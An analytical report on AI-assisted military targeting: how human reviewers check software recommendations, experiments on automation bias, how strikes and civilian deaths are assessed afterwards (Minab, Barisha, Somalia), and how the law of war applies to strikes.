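The strike cell in Kabul reached its wrong conclusion without help from software. Maven can produce a conclusion for a person to accept or reject. In March 2026, Admiral Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). That September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

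### What a real check requires

An approval is a check only if the person giving it could find a mistake and would act on it. That person needs time and evidence other than the recommendation, such as a recent photograph if the target is a building. Rereading the software's summary adds little, because it comes from the same record as the recommendation. Senior officers may not know how the intelligence they rely on was produced. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders in Israel did not include this information.

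The reviewer also needs enough training to know where the software tends to fail, and must be able to reject its recommendations without being penalised. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and how officers are evaluated determine whether officers treat judgement as an obligation or as "friction to be minimized". If a headquarters rates its targeting cell by the number of targets approved per shift, every rejection makes the reviewer look slow.

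### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

To review 1,000 targets in a day at an hour each, a headquarters would need about 42 teams working round the clock. If each review took two minutes, it would need fewer than two teams.

| Time on each target | Teams at work at any moment | Teams needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 41.7 | 125 |
| 10 minutes | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| 2 minutes | 1.4 | 4.2 |
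| 20 seconds | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla divides the day by roughly 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each. For the military's goal of 1,000 targets an hour, he gets less than four seconds. His calculation assumes that the whole military reviews one target at a time. If 42 teams split 500 targets a day, they would have two hours for each target.

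The strike rate doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because staff prepare many of the targets in a planned campaign months or years earlier. Analysts may have spent a week on a target that took a minute to approve on the day. Someone still has to confirm shortly before the strike that their conclusion holds. If comparing a record with a current image takes ten minutes, seven teams working around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day, and a military that can strike that many could probably staff those teams. The ten minutes is a guess, and a doubtful image would take much longer.

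### Experiments with aircraft

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse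 to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

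| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

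The third row is more useful than the second because it leaves out rounds in which the advice was right. By that measure, wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about one time in twelve.

The severe under-trust shown in the last row is probably overstated. Kahn and colleagues describe looking at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' percentages rest on 516 rounds, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those rounds, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Including these rounds would also make the 8.3 per cent somewhat too low as a measure of how often cadets gave way when they and the AI disagreed.

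The civilians' practice score was close to chance, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task doesn't seem to explain it. West Point's training in AI may explain it, but the experiment can't show that. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots were familiar.

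The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had assigned the right and wrong advice at random, so the label did not indicate which advice was better. Relying on such labels is a good habit only if the people who write them have tested the software properly.

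### Experiments with decisions to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the largest military study so far. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

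This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes, because the study compared approval rates for two sources. Soldiers could be warier of software than of colleagues and still approve too many bad targets from both. The setting also matters. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reproduced the study's abstract, wondered whether people behave differently under scrutiny, given the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

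Australian researchers found that soldiers may ignore the software. In a 2024 experiment for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and could click the mouse to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

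The cadets made enough mistakes that the labels could have helped them considerably. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, their estimates for one set of clips imply that cadets chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera, meaning they usually shot him. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

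People can cause deaths by rejecting correct information as well as by trusting wrong information. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error in two 2003 accidents with Patriot missile batteries, in which mistakes by the automated system and a practice of defaulting to its settings contributed to three deaths.

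Less is known about how well experienced officers check recommendations. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI. Their answers may not predict how well they check a target after reviewing hundreds of others in the same shift.

### How far the experiments resemble targeting

People in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's software can propose a target before the reviewer has formed any opinion. Someone who has already committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, so these experiments may well understate automation bias.

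The advice was also wrong about half the time. A useful targeting system is right far more often, and that can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of boredom or fatigue.

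The aircraft experiments tested only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. If some users relied on Maven to flag old records, the failure at Minab was partly an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Finally, participants could usually see the evidence, such as a wing or a camera. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and the same caution applies to reassuring results. The Australian experiment is relevant to software that labels objects in a video, but hardly to a system such as Lavender, which scores people on data the reviewer may never see.

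### Better judgement or a formality

People make many targeting errors without using software, and software could catch some of them. It can compare every record on a target list with the newest image and flag reports that disagree, without the fatigue that affects people checking a long list. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Van Roo argues that the better question about Minab is whether more software, checking targets against current intelligence, would have flagged the discrepancy in time.

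This case is most convincing when the software looks for reasons to reject a target, because a false alarm then takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas a target proposed by mistake can get people killed if nobody catches the error. There is still little evidence of the benefit in practice. Shabibi found none in Somalia, and the only published result for Palantir's added checks is a report that they caught some anomalies.

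Critics reply that pressure makes human review a formality. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision of autonomous weapons into "rubber-stamping". Something similar could happen when people review targets recommended by software. If 1 per cent of the targets on a list are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time and will finish before colleagues who check. His commander may see no reason to replace him until he approves a serious mistake, such as a strike on a school.

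A reviewer can also judge only the targets the software shows, and checking those more carefully won't reveal any it left out. The War on the Rocks article distinguishes classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from a process that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice.

Soldiers in the experiments often resisted the machine's advice, so the critics' psychological claim seems too sweeping. But an army can turn approval into a formality without anyone being biased. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels their commanders accepted. The officers Abraham interviewed dispute this. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lay in the commanders' rules,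 and training operators to be more sceptical would not have solved it.

Shereshevsky sees a greater danger in the number of targets. In his illustration, people using traditional methods might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. Armies have never had to attack every lawful target, and often they couldn't have. Even reviewers who made no mistakes could therefore approve far more destruction than before. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and says it is an open question whether armies without such software would destroy much less.

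### Showing the age of the data and the software's confidence

The easiest remedy is to put more information on the screen. The confidence a system states influences people, as the cadets showed, but it helps only if it is accurate. Explanations have a mixed record. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Teams given explanations did no better than teams shown only the AI's answer and confidence. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested adding a language model's written analysis to predictions about income and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

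These results give reason to doubt that a fluent summary from a language model will make reviewers more careful. They also complicate the Israeli finding that more detail removed the soldiers' aversion to software, which is an improvement only if the extra targets they approved were good ones.

Unlike an explanation, a date is something the reviewer can act on at once. If he sees "Last image: 2019", he can ask for a newer one. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task themselves. A screen that put the newest image beside the record would reduce the effort of checking in the same way. None of these experiments tested showing the age of data in targeting, so the case for doing so rests on reasoning and on what went wrong at Minab.

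### Reviewers who haven't seen the recommendation

A second reviewer who doesn't know what the software proposed can't defer to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a related method called cognitive forcing, which adds friction so that users think before accepting an answer. One way to do this would be to ask a reviewer to record what he thinks a building is before showing him the software's label.

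How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they use a different source from the first. If two people each miss 20 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 4 per cent. But if both read the same outdated database entry, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the rate could stay close to 20 per cent.

At an hour per review, checking all 1,000 targets a second time would also raise the number of teams needed from 42 to 84. A headquarters short of staff could reserve second reviews for old records, sites near protected places and a random sample of the rest.

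### Planting errors to test reviewers

A commander can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by counting how often each agrees with the software, since both will agree most of the time if the software is good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Measuring it requires cases with known answers, which airports create by inserting fake weapons into the images that baggage screeners see.

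A targeting staff could test its reviewers by planting false entries, such as a clinic coded as a barracks. It would have to mix in valid targets and count how often reviewers wrongly rejected them, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It would also need to plant enough errors, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of about 25 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the staff would need the reviewer to catch 59 planted errors in a row.

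No published trial shows how well this test works in targeting. A planted target could be attacked, so the staff would have to run the test on a copy of the system or block planted entries from being sent on for attack.

### Limiting the tempo

The most direct way to protect review time is to limit the number of approvals. Ten teams that must spend at least 30 minutes on each target can approve no more than 480 a day, so a commander who wants more approvals needs more reviewers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure among the factors that affect how much people rely on a system, and links harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. This supports a limit in principle but doesn't show how many minutes are enough.

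A minimum review time doesn't ensure that reviewers use it well, as the earlier reviews of the Minab building showed. If it delayed fire against a launcher about to attack, it would also put the military's own people at risk. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* makes a similar point, that trusting the software too little can prolong approval for targeting and affect the outcome of a war. The minimum makes most sense for fixed sites, where a strike can usually wait.

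Members of Congress have proposed rules for decision-support software used in planning strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Pentagon's existing directive focuses on autonomous weapons. A useful rule would set the minimum check for each kind of target, including a current image of any building, and require the headquarters to record who did the check. Without such a record, a commander who needs more targets quickly can cut the time spent checking each one without anyone outside the headquarters knowing.

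## How strikes and civilian deaths are assessed afterwards

Investigators can compare what a strike hit with what headquarters staff expected, even though outsiders cannot see how carefully the staff checked the target. The US military does this through two separate assessments. Battle damage assessment measures what happened to the target, while a civilian harm assessment looks for dead and injured civilians, often in response to a report.

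### The three phases of battle damage assessment

Suppose a missile hits an air defence radar. In the first phase, analysts look at the physical damage, often using a single source such as the aircraft's video. In the second, they judge whether the radar can still work and how long repairs would take. In the third, they consider the whole air defence network and whether the commander needs to attack it again.

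If a school is recorded as a barracks, analysts could judge a strike on it successful in the first two phases, because the missile hit the intended building and made it unusable. They are more likely to notice the mistake in the third phase, when they review all the relevant images and other intelligence.

After the strike on the Minab school, staff finished the first two phases within a week, and their results pointed to the United States. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third phase, which the DIA almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike. A US official said the Pentagon's formal investigation was meant to replace it. He said the two could not run at the same time because the investigators had to be independent of Central Command and of any agency with a role in the strike.

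That makes some sense, since the DIA kept the outdated record of the school. But one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time, and that the investigators could have used the DIA's work as evidence. The reviews also have different purposes. An inquiry into who was at fault can take months, but US forces were still bombing Iran and needed to know quickly whether other records had the same problem.

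A single anonymous source gave CNN another motive for the delay. In June 2025 the DIA carried out a third-phase assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for a request, and press reports of its findings undermined President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were upset, the agency's director lost his job, and the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat.

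### Who can report deaths, and what counts as credible

Federal law requires the Pentagon's policy to give the public a way to submit allegations of civilian deaths, according to a review of civilian protection by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). In practice, it can be hard to find an office that will accept them. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of casualties to Southern Command, which had no mechanism for receiving it. The Pentagon redirected Airwars to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

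Staff then decide whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. The Pentagon's instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets that standard. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, uses it in its annual casualty report to Congress.

Counting civilian deaths only when they are more than 50 per cent likely can distort the total, even if the standard seems fair for a single case. Suppose ten strikes each have a 40 per cent chance of having killed three civilians. The expected number of deaths is 12, but the official count is zero. Cases with a 60 per cent chance create the opposite error, because the military counts them all in full. The total is too low if most cases have weak evidence, which is likely when the military can't visit the site.

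Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026) reports that Central Command assessed strikes in Yemen in 2025 using US intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting. An aerial image of a collapsed roof cannot show who was under it. In Somalia, Amnesty International interviewed 150 people about US strikes, and none had ever spoken to a Somali or American official about the strikes. Its adviser Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as Amnesty could tell, Africa Command did not investigate on the ground.

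The first assessment of a strike can be wrong. The day after a strike near the Somali town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, the first civilian casualties it had confirmed in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019).

### Why military and outside counts differ

In its report for 2025, the Pentagon accepted that US forces had killed 153 civilians in Yemen, all in three incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the Pentagon's figures with Airwars' own. The Pentagon accepted five deaths in an attack on Sanaa, where Airwars had found three or four, and 80 at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had found at least 84. It accepted 68 deaths in the third incident, a strike on a detention centre for migrants.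 Airwars had referred all three cases to the military.

The two sides therefore roughly agree on the port and the house in Sanaa. But Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents across the whole campaign, so about 70 were in incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted. An official told The Intercept that 15 attacks were still under review (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). The Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group, counted 238 deaths.

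Counts also depend on who qualifies as a civilian. US forces killed more than 120 people in 2025 in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and the administration called them "narcoterrorists". The Pentagon's total of civilian deaths for that year includes none of them, but accounts differ on why. The Intercept's sources said the Pentagon's report found no civilians among them, while CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) describes the count as leaving out the boat attacks.

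The official count covers only US-operated weapons, so it omits strikes that American intelligence made possible but an ally carried out. Outside monitors struggle to work out whose aircraft carried out a strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the group added a category for unknown international forces in 2024 because Turkey and others were by then active there. Its estimate of civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007 is 91 to 167. Relatives may also deny that a dead man was a fighter, and monitors who work from local reports can't always tell whether he was.

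Still, the difference can be too large for such doubts to explain. When Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, Airwars thought the true number could approach 140 (The Intercept, 2020).

Few militaries other than that of the United States publish civilian casualty figures, as Airwars acknowledges. US officials have also revised old figures, and their report for 2025 added nine deaths and 14 injuries from earlier years, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026).

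### Operation Haymaker and the unidentified dead

Some of the most quoted figures on whom drones kill come from Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan from January 2012 to February 2013. The campaign's airstrikes killed 35 of their intended targets and 219 other people, according to leaked military documents that Common Dreams' *'A Phenomenal Gamble'* (2015) describes. This means that 86 per cent of the dead were not the intended targets. The better-known figure of nearly 90 per cent covers only five months of the campaign.

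Some of the 219 may have been armed men travelling with the target, whom US forces could have attacked lawfully. The documents don't show how many, because the military labelled unknown men it had killed "enemies killed in action". The source of the leak said the military kept that label unless evidence proved otherwise. On these figures alone, the civilian share of the deaths could be anywhere from zero to 86 per cent.

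Such evidence would rarely emerge by itself, because nobody visits the site of most airstrikes to identify the bodies. The label also affects other statistics. If a strike kills six unidentified people and the military records them as enemies, the strike is counted as causing no civilian casualties. That may partly explain why McNeal found that fewer than 1 per cent of the planned operations he examined had harmed civilians.

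### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after Project Maven's image-recognition models reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
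| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be due to chance, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine.

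The rules for strikes changed as well as the software. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on contractors.

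The timing suggests that the new rules mattered more than Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the nine months of 2017 after the designation, a pace of about 45 a year, and 47 in 2018. The big increase therefore came before the software, and the pace barely changed in Maven's first year. Amnesty's counts don't exactly match Airwars', but they also show that much of Shabibi's "before" period already fell under the looser rules.

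Attributing the strikes is also a problem. The study's deaths for the two periods add up to at least 104, more than the minimum of 91 that Airwars gave for all declared or likely US actions since 2007. The study probably includes some alleged strikes that Airwars leaves out of its running total because the evidence of US involvement is weaker.

Maven may still have contributed to civilian deaths. If it found targets that analysts would have missed, it led to some of the additional strikes, and comparing deaths per strike would not show that effect. To separate Maven's effect from other causes, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without its help in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

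The study counts against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since deaths per strike should then have fallen, unless looser rules cancelled out the benefit. According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Asked about the findings, Palantir said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

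### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, whom they were driving home, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had spent the day working at an olive press.

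The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, as Shabibi recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. But it could not identify who was inside, and the commander had little time to find out during the raid. If Maven had missed the vehicle too, the three men would probably have got home. Better detection can lead to more mistaken attacks if the force doesn't also get better at identifying what it has detected.

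### Longer watching and smaller weapons

Supporters of drones argue that these aircraft should spare civilians, because they carry small missiles and can circle for a day until a target is alone. A Hellfire missile weighs about 50 kg, compared with 227 kg for a common guided bomb. The killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader, in Kabul in July 2022 fits this argument. US intelligence studied his routine for months and learned that he liked to stand on a balcony. Two missiles killed him there, and US officials said his family, inside the house, were unharmed.

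In Pakistan, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 89 civilian deaths in 128 drone strikes in 2010 and no more than four in 27 strikes in 2013. Civilian deaths per strike fell from at least 0.7 to 0.15 or less, so drones can be used in ways that kill far fewer civilians. The CIA had drones in both years, so the difference must lie in how it used them, perhaps in stricter rules or better intelligence.

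Larry Lewis, who studies civilian casualties at the research organisation CNA, examined classified data from Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, which could explain part of the difference. In Kabul in 2021, a strike killed members of the Ahmadi family even though it involved six drones and only one missile.

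### The civilian harm plan of 2022

In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Under the plan, staff were to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them in more depth (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The plan also provided for "red teams" to challenge mistaken identifications, and a database of civilian harm that all commands would share. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would support them.

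The inspector general found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. Hiring had been slow even before the change of president, and the steering committee didn't settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the work.

The work then largely stopped. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing the center or shrinking it severely. Hegseth never announced a decision, but the steering committee stopped meeting. The Army ended its funding for the red-team instructors and for the database, which had been due to begin operating that October. Within the year, the center's staff fell from 40 to nine, and Central Command had one specialist left.

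Congress has not repealed the laws that require a civilian casualty policy and a working center. The inspector general asked for a plan to comply with them, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that a plan was needed. Just Security raises doubts about the inspector general's political independence because the administration had dismissed the previous one. An office under such pressure would be more likely to play the cuts down, so these doubts don't make the findings less believable. The center's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" for that reason, according to The Intercept (2026).

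Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, but the reaction may lead him to restore part of it, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

The remaining staff have turned to software. The center used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands more complete information about the civilians in an area, and a defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". In an Army exercise, a separate AI assistant cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the assessments were.

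### Whether anyone checks the results

In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions were used against Iran. He also said the command could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database could have helped it do so. By July Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

If Central Command took up all 30 of Airwars' Yemen incidents and closed half of them in the 16 months to August 2026, then at the same pace it would need nearly 27 years to clear a backlog of 300 cases from Iran.

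Lewis argues that checking the result of a strike matters more than whether a person or a machine chose the target, because mistakes that nobody examines will happen again. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND and CNA assessment that he helped to write, argues that reviews after a strike let the force learn from it and so should accompany the precautions taken beforehand.

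The Minab and Barisha strikes both support him. At Minab, people let the school's record go out of date, while at Barisha, software found the vehicle. After both strikes, the military did not tell the public what it had learned, and after Minab it did not tell most of its own officers either. But whether an army relies on people or software still affects how much checking it needs. A careless analyst gets some targets wrong, whereas a faulty model can repeat the same error in every headquarters that uses it and produce targets much faster than one investigator can review the strikes.

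To learn which of the two makes more mistakes, the military would have to record what first proposed each target, which rules applied and whom each strike killed. In Somalia, Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

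## How the law of war applies to listing and striking targets

Whether a strike was lawful depends mostly on the attackers' decision: whom or what they aimed at, what they knew, and what they could have found out. The number of dead is not enough to establish legality, because civilians may die in a lawful attack and an attack can break the law even if it hurts nobody.

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but Just Security describes its central articles on targets and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. A reviewer should take the legal questions in order, because a careful casualty estimate does not make a strike lawful if the attacker had no right to rely on the rules of war.

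### Whether there is an armed conflict

The law of war applies between states as soon as one uses armed force against another, so it has covered the US strikes on Iran since the first missile. The UN Charter determines whether the United States had the right to start that war, but the targeting rules are the same either way.

Fighting against a group is harder to classify. In the Tadić case in 1995, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required protracted armed violence involving an organised armed group for an armed conflict to exist. Judges in later cases assessed the intensity of the violence by how often the sides clashed, what weapons they used, and how many people fled or died. They also considered whether the group had commanders, discipline and a supply of arms. Riots, isolated attacks and ordinary crime don't qualify as armed conflict.

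Outside an armed conflict, human rights law governs killing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that under this law officials may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort, and in proportion to the threat.

| | In an armed conflict | Outside one |
|---|---|---|
| Whom officials may kill | Fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | Someone who threatens life, if nothing less will stop him |
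| A fighter asleep in bed | A lawful target | Not a lawful target |
| A chance to capture him | Most governments see no general duty to take it | They must take it |
| Bystanders | The expected harm must not be excessive | Officials must minimise any risk to them |

Two missiles killed Ayman al-Zawahiri while he was standing on a balcony. If he was a fighter in a continuing war, the attackers didn't need to show that he was about to attack. Under the human rights standard, they did need to show this, and they had studied his routine for months, which suggests there was no sudden emergency.

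### Strikes far from a battlefield

The US government has argued since 2001 that it is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", and that the conflict has no fixed borders. In her 2014 essay *Cross-Border Targeted Killings*, the law professor Brooks thought this reading plausible, but far from the only plausible one. She saw no logical reason why only states could fight wars, and thought the scale of the 11 September attacks made it reasonable to call them an act of war.

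She objected to the "associated forces" category. Officials defined these forces as organised armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its partners, but refused to publish a list. An observer could see who was fighting beside whom in Afghanistan, but this was much harder in Somalia or Yemen, where a group might share al-Qaeda's ideology without taking part in its war.

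The ICRC has argued that a fighter who moves to a country with no fighting doesn't take the armed conflict with him, so the authorities there must treat him as a criminal suspect. The US replies that this would give him a refuge wherever the local police are too weak to arrest him. Both arguments have merit, and the disagreement mostly concerns places such as rural Yemen, where an arrest may be impossible.

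Strikes also need a basis in American law. Congress's 2001 authorisation covers those behind the 11 September attacks and those who harboured them. Congress had rejected a broader draft from the Bush administration that would have allowed force against any future terrorism or aggression. Brooks thought officials had used the word "associates" to regain much of the power Congress had refused. She did not go as far as calling the strikes illegal, and she accepted that a president may act against a truly imminent threat without asking Congress.

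### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that officials said were carrying drugs. In October the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the crews were unlawful combatants. Supporters of the strikes point out that overdoses kill far more Americans in a year than al-Qaeda did in 2001.

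The test for an armed conflict, though, concerns fighting between organised forces, and a death from an overdose isn't part of such fighting. The cartels had not been waging a campaign of attacks on US forces, and the administration published no evidence that the crews belonged to a group with a military command. A Justice Department lawyer told lawmakers that the strikes were too one-sided to count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. The resolution uses its own terms, so this doesn't strictly contradict the claim of an armed conflict, but if the strikes were that one-sided, they are hard to describe as protracted violence between two sides.

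By the ordinary test, no armed conflict with the cartels existed when the strikes began. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes violated human rights law, which bars officials from killing a suspected smuggler who isn't threatening anyone's life. The United States has long maintained that its main human rights treaty doesn't apply to its conduct abroad, so two governments disputing a strike may not agree on which treaty applies.

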